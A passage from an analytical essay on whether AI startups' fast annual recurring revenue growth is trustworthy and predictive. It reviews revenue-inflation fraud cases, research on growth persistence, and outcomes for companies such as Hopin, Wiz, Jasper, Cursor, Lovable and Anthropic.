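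A grand jury charged Lachwani with 16 counts in 2022. In April 2023, he pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and one of securities fraud. He admitted that he had counted revenue from people who never agreed to pay and from customers who had left, and had overstated what real customers owed. A year later, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and fined him $1 million. The SEC also charged HeadSpin, on the grounds that Lachwani had acted for the company as its chief executive. It asked only for an order against further violations (SEC, 2022), and imposed no penalty because HeadSpin had investigated the fraud and made up for much of the harm, according to the SEC's *Remediation Helps Tech Company Avoid Penalties* (2022).

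### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London startup that promised to build apps with AI, raised more than $500 million from investors including Microsoft and SoftBank. When it sought an emergency loan in 2024, it forecast $220 million in sales for the year. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the company later put actual sales at about $50 million. The lenders seized most of its cash, and in May 2025 it announced it would enter insolvency proceedings.

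Builder.ai's board had also received inflated figures. Provisional accounts cut 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million and 2023 sales from $180 million to about $45 million, according to DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, which cites the Financial Times. Growth was about 22% both before and after the revision, so an investor who looked only at the growth rate would not have noticed the inflated sales. Builder.ai had also recorded sales that went uncollected for very long periods, according to the same report. Comparing recorded sales with bank receipts should reveal this problem.

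That comparison can miss cases where two companies bill each other for roughly equal amounts. Builder.ai and the Indian social media company VerSe allegedly did this between 2021 and 2024, according to documents described in Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025). If both sides pay, the bank records show real money arriving, as they did when dot-com companies paid each other for adverts. VerSe denies the allegation, according to AllMind's *Builder.ai Faked Business With Indian Firm VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say*.

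Whether anyone at Builder.ai committed a crime is unresolved. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reports that US investigators were looking into possible wire and securities fraud and demanded a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor. The finance chief had left in 2023, and the company never replaced him. NeuronFeed reports that the company and its founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had denied misreporting, and that the status of the US investigation is unclear.

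The lenders fared better than the shareholders. Their contract let them take cash when the company defaulted, and one lender took $37 million, leaving only $5 million in restricted funds, according to eWeek. The lenders had not necessarily checked the figures more carefully than the shareholders.

### Cluely's false claim

Cluely's chief executive, Roy Lee, retracted his claim that the company's ARR had doubled to $7 million in a week. In March 2026 he called it "the only blatantly dishonest thing" he had said publicly online, according to TelecomLive's *Silicon Valley's hottest AI metric is also its least trusted*. In a post quoted by Longform.social, Lee said the company's ARR at the time was $2.7 million from consumers and $2.5 million from businesses, and gave an annualized run rate of $6.3 million. The $7 million claim was 35% above the combined ARR and 11% above the run rate.

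Lee said he had made up the figure during an unexpected call from a reporter. Bort writes in *Cluely CEO Roy Lee Admits to Publicly Lying about Revenue Numbers* that this misrepresents how and why he gave TechCrunch the number.

The false figure can't explain Cluely's best-known funding round. The company had already raised $15 million when *Building Cluely* (Kim, Torenberg and Lee, 2025) discussed its growth in June 2025, before Lee made the claim. Lying to a reporter isn't automatically securities fraud, but it can become part of a case if investors rely on the lie when they buy shares.

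### The cases of 2026

In January 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against Gökçe Güven, the founder of Kalder, which ran loyalty programmes for brands. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charged With Fraud* alleges that Güven raised about $7 million after claiming $1.2 million in ARR and 26 brands "using Kalder". Prosecutors say that some of the brands had only short, heavily discounted pilots and others had no agreement with Kalder. They also say that Güven kept two sets of books and sent investors the false one. An outside accounting firm had prepared the accurate set, so an investor who asked that firm might have discovered the difference.

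In April, prosecutors revealed charges against the former chief executive and finance chief of iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for business training and automation. The two executives allegedly invented "virtually all" of its customers and revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The company had gone public by merging with a listed shell company, so even being publicly traded doesn't guarantee that a company's revenue is real.

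In January, the SEC sued former executives of Near Intelligence and the former head of its largest client. They allegedly exchanged inflated invoices that added at least $37.3 million in revenue, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Charges Ex-Near Intelligence CEO for Alleged Fraud* (2026). In September, authorities arrested the chief executive of a failed tax-compliance startup for allegedly lying about its revenue and her credentials, according to Law360's *Defunct Tax Startup CEO Charged In $13.3M Investor Fraud*.

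These are allegations. Courts have also imposed longer sentences than Lachwani's. The founder of YouPlus, an AI startup, received 30 months in prison for giving investors false financial and product information, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Start-Up Founder Sentenced To 2.5 Years In Prison*. Wilkins (2026), in *Tech CEO's Ridiculous Excuse Falls Apart in Court, Sentenced to Prison*, reports that another startup chief executive received five years for defrauding investors of $300 million.

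The HeadSpin, Kalder and iLearningEngines cases all involved allegedly invented documents or customers, so they offer little guidance on how a court would treat a founder who counted real contracts too generously. The known cases also can't show how common fraud is, because a startup that inflates its ARR and later reaches the inflated figure may never be investigated. The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) advises companies to make sure their internal records support what they say about revenue and customer retention.

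### Could ARR get a standard definition?

Attempts to standardize annual recurring revenue (ARR) have so far been voluntary. The SaaS Metrics Standards Board publishes a definition, and Garry Tan of Y Combinator has told founders what they may not count. Araki proposes that companies report revenue from usage customers haven't committed to separately, beside ARR, as "experimental run-rate revenue." This would show fast-growing usage without presenting it as recurring, but founders would have little reason to adopt the label if their competitors still called everything ARR.

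Garfinkle found that venture capitalists broadly agreed the industry will move from ARR toward retention, daily use and profit per customer. Those measures need definitions too, since a company can choose what counts as an active user, just as it does with recurring revenue.

The disagreement continued in October 2026, when Chang (2026) reported in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth* that founders and investors were questioning whether companies clearly separate active business from contracts that haven't produced sales. After the dot-com disputes over gross and net revenue, the SEC could give listed companies guidance on what to report. But investors in private startups would probably have to enforce a common definition themselves, by refusing to invest until a company uses it.

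## Does fast early growth predict later growth?

Even when a company's reported growth is real, investors have to guess how much of it will continue. They often start with a rule from Scale Venture Partners, a US venture firm that invests in business software. Vitus (2012), in *Predictable Growth Decay in SaaS Companies*, compared growth in successive years at software companies with revenue between $1 million and $1 billion. Each year's growth was typically about 85% of the previous year's, a growth persistence of 0.85. Salesforce, for example, grew 84%, 76% and 60% in the three years it took to go from $100 million to $500 million in revenue, so its persistence was 0.90 and then 0.79.

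O'Driscoll (2018), in *Understanding the Mendoza Line for SaaS growth*, estimates that the best software companies have a growth persistence of 0.80 to 0.85, meaning that each year's growth rate is 80% to 85% of the previous year's. He uses this to work out which startups could still go public. A company with $10 million in ARR that expects to grow 77% next year would pass $100 million in about six years. By then its growth would have slowed to 23%, which O'Driscoll considers roughly the minimum for going public.

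### Where the rule stops working

Scale's rule doesn't cover AI companies during their fastest growth. Vitus left out companies growing by less than 10% or more than 120% a year because few rules seemed to apply to them. O'Driscoll (2018), in *Footnotes on the Mendoza Line*, also says the rule fails below $10 million in revenue. A company that goes from $2 million to $100 million in a year has grown 4,900%. With persistence of 0.85, it would have about $4.3 billion in ARR a year later, an absurd forecast for almost any startup. The rule becomes usable once growth slows to about 120%, but by then investors have already had to value the company during its fastest growth without it.

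The estimate also comes mostly from companies that did well. O'Driscoll found average persistence of 0.82 at 44 listed software companies over five years. In Scale's own portfolio, median persistence was 0.84 for companies that later listed, but only 0.70 for the whole portfolio. The difference compounds over time, so a company that has $10 million in ARR and grows 100% next year would have about $150 million after five years with persistence of 0.84, and about $84 million with 0.70.

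O'Driscoll also plotted the early growth of 21 software companies that later went public, and most of the points were above the minimum growth rate. But O'Driscoll picked those companies because they had succeeded, so the plot can't show how many others grew just as fast and then stalled.

### Newer estimates are lower or more scattered

Scale still used 0.85 in a 2024 update, according to Kellblog's *Startup Growth Trajectories and the SaaS Mendoza Line*. Point Nine, another venture firm, found much more variation when it tested the rule on its own data. Its *Persistence and predictability of SaaS growth* uses 218 pairs of consecutive years from 75 listed software companies. Median persistence, the second year's growth rate divided by the first's, was 0.89, but only 71 pairs were between 0.8 and 1. Growth sped up in more than a third of the pairs. One year's growth explained only 29% of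 the variation in the next year's.

Point Nine's portfolio is more like the companies venture investors choose between. It provided 96 pairs of years from 29 companies, most with $1 million to $20 million in ARR. Median persistence was 0.75, but more than two thirds of the pairs were far above or below that.

Persistence may also be lower for faster growers. In the line that best fits Point Nine's listed companies, next year's growth is 0.43 times this year's plus 21 percentage points. A company growing 50% would grow 42.5% the next year, a persistence of 0.85, but one growing 100% would grow 64%, a persistence of 0.64. Point Nine distrusts the 21 points because they imply that slow companies speed up. Still, the pattern is a reason not to apply an average persistence to an exceptionally high growth rate.

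Growth persisted much less in the most recent large sample. ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)* covers more than 700 private software companies that grew at least 20% in 2024. Their median persistence in 2025 was 0.43, and only the top quarter reached 0.80. At 0.43, the $10 million company in the example above would have $38 million in ARR after five years, about a quarter of what it would have at 0.84.

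ChartMogul also shows what happened to companies that started at different speeds.

| Growth in 2025 | Companies that grew 25 to 49% in 2024 | Companies that grew 200% or more in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 54% | 33% |
| 25 to 99% | 42% | 32% |
| 100 to 199% | 3% | 23% |
| 200% or more | 1% | 13% |

The fast growers were about nine times as likely as the slower group to at least double their revenue in 2025 (36% versus 4%), so fast growth did help predict later growth. But a third of the fast growers almost stopped growing. More than half grew by less than 75% after growing by at least 200%, so their persistence was below 0.375, which is lower than any value in the earlier pricing table.

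These figures may understate the prospects of a company near $100 million. The sample includes companies with as little as $10,000 in monthly recurring revenue, and ChartMogul says 2025 was notably worse than 2024. Selecting companies by their 2024 growth also brings in some that had one lucky year. If a small company signed one huge customer in 2024, that contract would put it in the fast group, and its growth would probably drop the next year even if nothing went wrong.

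### What is known about AI companies

None of these estimates separates AI companies from other software companies. Bessemer's figures for its "shooting stars" come closest. The group's yearly growth slowed from 300% to 233% and then 158%, which gives persistence of 0.78 and then 0.68. But Bessemer chose these startups for their fast growth, so the averages leave out similar companies that stalled. Its even faster "supernovas" had only two years of revenue, enough to calculate one growth rate but not persistence.

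Larger samples compare companies of different sizes at a single point in time. Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) uses financial data that more than 10,000 startups report to their investors. At the end of 2025, the median AI company with $1 million to $20 million in annualized revenue was growing 73% a year, compared with 39% for other companies. Above $20 million, the medians were almost the same, at 30% and 27%. High Alpha's 2025 survey shows a milder decline. AI-native companies grew 110% at $1 million to $5 million in ARR, 90% at $5 million to $20 million, and 60% in the next revenue band.

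Standard Metrics points out that most of the larger AI companies started before the current boom, so today's small ones may not lose their advantage when they pass $20 million. The fastest tenth of the larger AI companies were still growing by at least 262% a year, against 211% for the fastest tenth of other companies. A startup that reaches $100 million in a year or two belongs with these outliers, at least at first, and the median is little help in predicting how long it will stay among them.

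The growth advantage of smaller AI companies disappeared for about 18 months and then came back sharply. Standard Metrics thinks this fits a cycle in which businesses buy AI, pause to review their budgets and then buy again. If so, a startup's growth will look more persistent than it is if the startup raises money during a buying wave.

### Few companies stay on the fast-growth lists

George Foster, an accounting professor at Stanford, and four colleagues studied seven published lists of fast-growing companies. *Your Company Is on a High-Growth List!* (Waikar, 2024) reports that only 30% of companies stayed on a list for a second year, and fewer than 10% stayed for three years in a row. The pattern was the same across continents and in technology and other sectors.

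The 30% figure is inflated because the lists compare current revenue with revenue three or four years earlier. Two consecutive lists share most of the same period, so one year of very fast growth can keep a company on both. Foster estimates that fewer than 5% would return if the lists used one-year growth. The figure could also be too low, because companies apply for these lists themselves and Foster suspects that those whose growth has slowed don't bother.

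A company can also drop off a list while still growing quickly. Suppose a list requires 250% growth. A company that grows 300% one year and 200% the next has a persistence of 0.67 and drops off, even though its revenue tripled in the second year. A low return rate can still be better than chance. If a list consisted of 500 companies chosen at random each year from 50,000 eligible ones, only 1% would return.

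Most companies that stop growing fast stay in business. SSTI's *Recent Research* describes a study of companies that appeared on the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing private US firms, between 2000 and 2008. Five years after appearing, 75.2% were still private companies, 11.2% had merged or been sold, and 1.2% had gone public. Another 12.2% had closed or could not be traced. A company that survives but grows slowly may be an acceptable result for an investor who paid an ordinary price, but it is a large loss for one who paid 50 or 100 times annual recurring revenue (ARR).

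### Revenue growth lasts longer than profit growth

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003), the classic study of listed companies, counted how many US companies grew faster than the median company five years in a row between 1951 and 1998. If each year's growth were a coin toss, 3.1% would have done so. For sales, 6.3% did, twice as many as expected by chance. For profit after nearly all costs, 3.0% did, no better than chance.

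Past growth predicted later growth in sales but not in profit. Among companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for three years and that survived another three, 22.8% beat it in all three later years too, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. For profit growth, the figure was 12.5%, the same as chance.

Chan and colleagues explain that a company can keep sales growing by cutting prices, offering easier credit or expanding into markets where it earns little, all of which hurt profit. Competitors also tend to reduce unusually high profits. Chan and colleagues had in mind the internet companies of the 1990s, whose sales rose while their losses mounted. An AI startup that resells expensive computing at a thin margin could do the same for several years.

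The study is less useful for judging growth as fast as that of these AI companies. The median company's sales grew by about 11% a year, so beating the median was much easier than tripling revenue. The sample also consists of listed companies, and those that later disappeared had fewer long runs of above-median sales growth than those that survived. Still, the result for sales seems to have held up. According to Stockopedia's *Where is the best place to look for multi baggers*, the hedge fund Verdad Capital repeated the analysis for 1997 to 2021 and found that 5.9% of US companies had five-year runs of above-median sales growth.

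### Startups that expand early fail more often

*When do startups scale?* (Lee and Kim, 2024) found that startups that expanded quickly were more likely to fail, which suggests that early speed is not purely a sign of strength. Lee and Kim used 6.3 million job adverts from more than 38,000 US startups founded after 2010, and dated the start of scaling from a company's first advert for a manager or salesperson. Startups that scaled within six to twelve months of founding were 20 to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They were no more likely to go public or be acquired.

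The 20 to 40% increase in the failure rate of early scalers is relative to the rate for other startups. If 30 of every 100 other startups failed, 36 to 42 of every 100 early scalers would. The average startup in the study took four years to start scaling.

Lee and Kim think the main danger is committing to an idea before testing it. Startups that scaled early were much less likely to test different versions of a product on different users. Scaling early can keep imitators out, but on average this benefit did not outweigh the risk. Weak founders may also be more inclined to rush, in which case waiting would not have saved them.

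The study measures hiring, not revenue, and AI companies can grow revenue quickly without hiring many people. Cursor reached $100 million in ARR with about 19 employees, so it may not count as an early scaler. A startup that raises a huge round after two good quarters and hires 50 salespeople fits the study's warning much better, even if its revenue is lower.

### How the results fit together

These findings look contradictory mainly because the researchers followed different companies and asked different questions. Suppose 100 startups each triple their revenue in a year and then grow like the fastest growers in ChartMogul's sample. Thirteen at least triple their revenue again, and 33 almost stop growing. Three researchers could study these startups and correctly report different results. One counts the startups that tripled again and reports that 87% did not. Another compares the group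 with slower companies and reports that fast growth predicts later fast growth. Ten years later, a third studies only the few that went public and finds high, steady persistence in their growth.

Looking only at successful companies is the biggest problem, because the signal's usefulness depends on how many fast and slow growers fail. Suppose 40 of 100 fast growers become durable businesses, and so do 50 of 1,000 slow growers. A fast grower then has a 40% chance of success, compared with 5% for a slow grower. But 60 of the 100 fast growers still fail, and 50 of the 90 durable companies grew slowly.

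Now suppose there had been 400 fast growers and still only 40 had become durable. Fast growth would then raise the chance of success only from 5% to 10%. But an investor who studied only the 90 durable companies would see the same 40 fast starters and 50 slow ones in both cases, and so couldn't tell how much fast growth improves the odds.

McKinsey's *Grow fast or die slow* covers nearly 3,000 software and internet companies between 1980 and 2012. About 28% reached $100 million in revenue and 3% reached $1 billion, so roughly one in nine of the $100 million companies went on to reach $1 billion. About a tenth of the $100 million companies were "supergrowers", which grew by 60% or more a year around the time they reached $100 million. Supergrowers were eight times as likely to reach $1 billion as the slowest group and three times as likely as the middle group.

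Together, these numbers imply that between a quarter and a half of the supergrowers reached $1 billion, and that at least half of the companies that reached it had not been supergrowers. So fast growth at $100 million was a strong signal in that period, but slower growth was a poor reason to rule a company out. However, McKinsey measured how fast companies were growing when they reached $100 million, not how quickly they got there. A company with $1 billion in revenue can also still lose money.

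### What a proper test would require

A study that could settle the question for AI would include every AI company that made its first sale in a given year, even those that never raised money or soon closed. After twelve months, researchers would record each company's revenue using one definition and mark those above a threshold set in advance, such as $10 million in ARR. They would then follow all the companies for five years and count how many in each group kept most of their revenue and earned enough margin to cover their operating costs.

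*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) shows how much the measured effect of venture funding depends on which companies are compared. The study covered almost all US business registrations from 1995 to 2005. Fewer than one company in 2,000 went public or sold itself successfully. A simple comparison suggested that venture funding made such an outcome 400 times as likely, but among companies that had looked similar at founding, the increase was at most sixfold. Most of the apparent effect came from comparing promising startups with restaurants, shops and other businesses that were never likely to go public.

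A test of fast growth could go wrong in the same way. Researchers would need to compare startups that sell similar products and have raised similar amounts, because a fast grower may just have more money or be in a busier market. For investors who meet companies at $100 million in revenue, researchers would also need to compare companies that took one year to get there with companies that took five. The slower companies would have already survived longer, an advantage they wouldn't have if all the companies were compared at month twelve.

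Existing data could supply part of this. Payment companies such as Stripe have data on startups from before anyone knows how they will turn out, but they miss payments made in other ways. Standard Metrics has detailed company accounts, but companies can opt out of its benchmarks, and some leave the platform when they close or are bought. Researchers would have to trace those companies and decide beforehand which takeovers count as successes, because some struggling companies are sold to avoid closing. If they can't find a company, they should report the result both with it counted as a failure and with it counted as a success.

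The sample must also be large enough. If four of Bessemer's ten supernovas became durable businesses, the true success rate for companies like them could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. With 40 successes out of 100, the range would narrow to about 30% to 50%.

The first companies to start selling after ChatGPT's release reached their twelfth month of sales around the end of 2023, so five years of subsequent results will not exist until the end of 2028.

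## What became of the companies that grew fastest?

Until a complete sample exists, investors have to learn from individual companies. They should choose cases by a rule that ignores what happened later, so that they don't pick only successes. A reasonable rule is $100 million in ARR or annualized revenue within about three years of the first sale. Wiz, Cursor, Lovable and Anthropic qualify. Hopin, which ran online events, and Jasper, which sold AI writing software, were near misses. They are included because investors priced both as if they would easily pass $100 million, and because the list would otherwise contain almost no failures. Builder.ai is excluded because its sales figures were badly inflated.

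### Hopin and the end of the lockdowns

Hopin launched in February 2020, weeks before the pandemic closed conference halls. Its software let organizers run conferences online, with stages, sponsors and networking sessions. By November it had $20 million in ARR, and Jules Maltz of the venture firm IVP told Sifted it was the fastest-growing company IVP had seen at that stage. In March 2021 Hopin reported $70 million in ARR and raised money at a $5.65 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Virtual events platform startup Hopin raises $400M on $5.65B valuation* (2021), which means investors were paying 81 times ARR.

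In *Investing in Hopin*, George and Krishnan (2021) explained why a16z joined that round. Hopin's founder, Johnny Boufarhat, kept presenting plans they thought were impossible and exceeding them within a few months. They took this as evidence of exceptional execution, and a weak company would normally struggle to do it repeatedly. But in 2020 almost every event organizer needed a product like Hopin's, so the results also reflected demand that the company had not created.

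Hopin may also have bought some of its growth. In January 2021 it acquired StreamYard, a live-streaming tool, for $250 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts StreamYard's revenue at about $40 million a year at the time, so Hopin paid about 6 times revenue. SiliconANGLE doesn't say whether Hopin's $70 million in ARR included StreamYard. If it did, Hopin's own products had only about $30 million in ARR, and Hopin's funding round two months later, at 81 times revenue, would have valued StreamYard's revenue at about $3.2 billion.

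Hopin raised another $450 million that August at a $7.75 billion valuation, according to Sifted's *Events scaleup Hopin raises at $7.75bn valuation* (2021). Within months, revenue from its events product was falling, two former employees told Williams for *Inside Hopin* (2022). Three described a significant drop in customer retention as physical events returned. The number of public events on Hopin's listings site fell from 15,000 to a few hundred, although the company said the site was not a priority and that it still hosted thousands of private events a month. ARR had approached $100 million and Boufarhat had talked of doubling it, but he later stopped quoting revenue at staff meetings.

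Former employees also called the product buggy and too complex, and said managers added features because one customer wanted them or a competitor had them. By then Hopin had hired in expectation of much faster growth. It grew from 23 employees in April 2020 to 1,100 in January 2022, then cut its staff to 505 by December, according to *Johnny Boufarhat steps down as CEO of Hopin* (Lewin, 2023).

The communications company RingCentral bought Hopin's events business in August 2023. It paid $15 million up front and agreed to pay up to $35 million more if the business met its targets, according to UKTN's *Pandemic-era unicorn Hopin sells events assets for £39m* (2023). The events business had $20 million in ARR at the time, the same as all of Hopin in November 2020. Insiders expected its ARR to drop to $10 million to $15 million within a year. RingCentral therefore paid between 0.75 and 2.5 times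 ARR.

Investors lost less than this price suggests, because Hopin still had much of their money. Hopin returned $581 million to them in October 2023, about 58% of the roughly $1 billion it had raised, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. In April 2024 it sold what was left, mostly StreamYard, to the Italian app company Bending Spoons for an undisclosed price, Skift Meetings reports. Employees' shares ended up worthless, but Boufarhat had sold $195 million of his own while investors still wanted them.

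### Wiz

Wiz, which finds security weaknesses in companies' cloud systems, also started in 2020. In 2022 it announced that it had gone from $1 million to $100 million in ARR in 18 months. By 2025 it had more than $1 billion in ARR and roughly half of the Fortune 100 as customers, according to The National CIO Review's *Google Finalizes $32B Acquisition of Wiz to Strengthen Cloud and AI Security*.

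Wiz refused a $23 billion offer from Google in 2024. The following March, Google (2025) announced that it would pay $32 billion in cash, 39% more than its first offer. The purchase closed on 11 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026). The price was at most 32 times Wiz's 2025 ARR, a high multiple for a company of that size.

Many customers use several cloud providers, so they want a security product that works on all of them. CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* reports that Google has promised to keep supporting customers on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. If Google broke that promise, it would probably lose some of the revenue it paid for. Neither the price nor the ARR shows whether Wiz made a profit.

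### Jasper

In 2021 Jasper started selling software that used OpenAI's models to write adverts, blog posts and other marketing text. In October 2022 it raised $125 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, with revenue of about $75 million expected for the year. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much of the same writing for free.

Jasper laid off staff in the summer of 2023 and replaced its chief executive that September. The Information reported that Jasper had also cut the internal value of its common shares by 20%. The company then focused on marketing departments at larger companies, which want features such as a consistent brand voice and are less likely to switch to a general chatbot.

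Jasper's early customers were real, and many had paid for months. Investors who checked its contracts and bank records in October 2022 would have found nothing wrong. They could have noticed that its main supplier was able to sell directly to the same customers, but they would have had to guess when it would.

### Cursor

Cursor went from $100 million in ARR to a $60 billion sale to SpaceX in less than two years. It had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of January 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Nordqvist cites, so it didn't sell for lack of money. But Cursor said a shortage of computing power had limited how far it could scale its own models, which were its best defence against Anthropic.

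In April, SpaceX and Cursor agreed to train models together, with SpaceX supplying the computing and Cursor supplying staff, data and software. SpaceX also got an option to buy Cursor and would have owed Cursor $10 billion if it did not buy the company, according to ServerNews' *SpaceXAI купила Cursor за $60 млрд* (2026). That payment would have been about a third of Cursor's November 2025 valuation. SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor in June, days after its own stock market listing (Dina, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, 2026).

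The multiple of price to revenue depends on which revenue an investor counts. Nordqvist divides the price by $2.6 billion in annualized revenue from businesses, reported in June, and gets 23. Sacra's multiple of 15 implies total annualized revenue of about $4 billion. Individual subscribers and growth over the summer could account for the difference between the two revenue figures.

SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares equal to about 3% of its total, so what Cursor's investors earn depends on when they sell. Cursor (2026) says SpaceX's computing power will let it offer better models at lower cost. When the sale closed, the companies had not said whether Cursor would keep the same access to models from SpaceX's competitors. If it loses that access, customers who want Anthropic's or OpenAI's models will have a reason to leave.

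### Lovable

Lovable, whose users build software by describing it in ordinary language, launched in November 2024 and passed $100 million in ARR about eight months later. By June 2026 it reported $500 million with 146 employees (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*). That is $3.4 million per employee, three times the average for Bessemer's supernovas. In September its co-founder Fabian Hedin put revenue at $600 million (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*).

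Lovable's growth may already be slowing. Revenue rose 20% in the three and a half months between those two reports, a pace that would not quite double it in a year. A journalist who interviewed Hedin recalled revenue of about $200 million the previous summer, so it had roughly tripled over the past year. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because both 2026 figures are round numbers and a company can pass a milestone well before it is reported.

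Investors have paid a lower multiple of revenue for Lovable as it has grown. *'Still day zero'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $400 million in August at a $13.3 billion valuation, double its $6.6 billion valuation eight months earlier. With revenue close to $600 million, the August valuation was about 22 times revenue. If revenue was about $200 million in December, the earlier valuation was 33 times revenue.

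At least one investor in that round wanted more than a financial return. One of the two lead investors was an EU fund that wants to keep successful startups in Europe. The other was Menlo Ventures, which also invests in Anthropic, one of Lovable's suppliers.

It is hard to judge retention from the figures Lovable publishes. The company reports that people at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use its product, but employees often found it on their own rather than through a company-wide contract. Hedin said that users own what they build and can move it elsewhere and run it themselves. Customers may like that freedom, but it also lets them cancel once they have finished an app.

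Lovable is trying to give customers reasons to stay. Since December it has added payments, security scanning and tools that help apps appear in search results, according to Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026). In its user survey, nearly 80% of respondents were building something they hoped would earn money, and more than a third of those were already earning some. Customers whose apps bring in money should be much less likely to leave than people trying out an idea. Some large companies also depend on the product. Deutsche Telekom has built more than 2,000 applications with it, according to Hedin.

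### Anthropic, with the accounts open

Anthropic is far larger than the startups investors usually judge at $100 million in revenue, but it once grew the same way. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that its revenue went from zero to about $100 million in 2023. It is the only AI company among these cases that is still independent and has public accounts of its own.

Those accounts show that growth is very fast but slowing. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with 144% in the previous quarter. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

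Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The operating loss is the more useful figure for judging whether revenue covers the company's costs.

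By that measure Anthropic is close to covering its costs, which is impressive for a company growing so fast. But it has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The commitments may be easy to meet if growth continues, but if it stops, Anthropic could be left paying for computing that its customers don't need.

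Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the listing price, on a day when the main US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

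At the closing price, Anthropic was worth at least $1.7 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who bought earlier in the year at a $965 billion valuation had a large paper gain. But one day of trading is very weak evidence about the business, and investors in the listing were still relying on several more years of fast growth.

### The outcomes side by side

Three older companies provide a longer record. Groupon sold discount vouchers, Slack sold a workplace messaging service, and Deel handles payroll for companies that hire abroad. Deel reached $100 million in ARR 20 months after launch, according to Sacra. Most of the other figures for these three come from company filings and announcements. Each valuation is from the funding round with a known price that was closest to the $100 million mark, so some date from months before or after the company reached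 it.

| Company | Time to $100 million | Valuation around then | Later revenue | What happened | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groupon | About 2 years | $1.35 billion (April 2010) | $493 million (2024) | Listed at about $12.7 billion (November 2011) | Company filings |
| Slack | About 2.5 years | $3.8 billion (April 2016) | $903 million (year to January 2021) | Sold to Salesforce for $27.7 billion (July 2021) | Company filings |
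| Deel | 20 months | $5.5 billion (October 2021) | Over $1 billion annualized (2025) | Private, valued at $17.3 billion (October 2025) | Sacra, company announcements |
| Wiz | 18 months, from $1 million | $6 billion (October 2021) | Over $1 billion ARR (2025) | Sold to Google for $32 billion in cash (March 2026) | The National CIO Review, Cleary Gottlieb, company announcements |
| Anthropic | About 1 year | About $18 billion (early 2024) | $17 billion in one quarter (third quarter of 2026) | Listed at $83 a share (November 2026) | Fortune, Stan, company statements |
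| Cursor | 1 year | $2.6 billion (end of 2024) | $2.6 billion annualized, businesses only (June 2026) | Sold to SpaceX for $60 billion in shares (August 2026) | Garfinkle, Nordqvist |
| Lovable | About 8 months | $1.8 billion (July 2025) | $600 million (September 2026) | Private, valued at $13.3 billion (August 2026) | Garfinkle, Constantin, Dina |
| Sierra | 7 quarters | $10 billion (September 2025) | Over $400 million ARR (November 2026) | Private, valued at $30 billion (November 2026) | Tunguz, Sierra |
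| Harvey | About 3 years, from founding | $5 billion (June 2025) | Over $400 million ARR (September 2026) | Private, valued at $15.6 billion (September 2026) | Tunguz, Stanciuc |
| Legora | Under 18 months, from $1 million | About $5.6 billion (2026) | Over $200 million ARR (October 2026) | Private, valued at $8.8 billion (October 2026) | Tunguz, Stanciuc |
| Hopin (near miss) | $70 million after 1 year | $5.65 billion (March 2021) | $20 million ARR, events only (2023) | Events business sold for $15 million to $50 million (August 2023) | SiliconANGLE, The Pragmatic Engineer, UKTN |
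| Jasper (near miss) | About $75 million in its second year | $1.5 billion (October 2022) | – | Common shares marked down by 20% (2023) | The Information |

The table leaves out startups that shrank before reaching $100 million in revenue, as do the average times to that mark. The near misses correct for this only slightly, because Hopin and Jasper were famous too.

### What separated them?

The pandemic helped both Hopin and Deel grow extremely quickly. Hopin's customers couldn't hold events in person, and Deel's began hiring people who worked from other countries. When restrictions ended, many events moved back to conference halls, but companies kept their remote employees. An investor looking only at revenue in early 2021 could not have known which kind of demand would last.

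Investors believed the pandemic had permanently changed live gatherings, according to Axios' *Hopin, once valued at $7.6 billion, makes some major changes* (2023). The Information reports that they kept calling Hopin a once-in-a-generation company even after restrictions lifted. Hopin's fast growth seems to have made them more confident that the change would last, although it was little evidence of what people would do once they could travel.

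AI companies face a similar uncertainty, since some customers buy mainly because their managers told them to try AI. Investors have to ask each customer what would make them stop paying.

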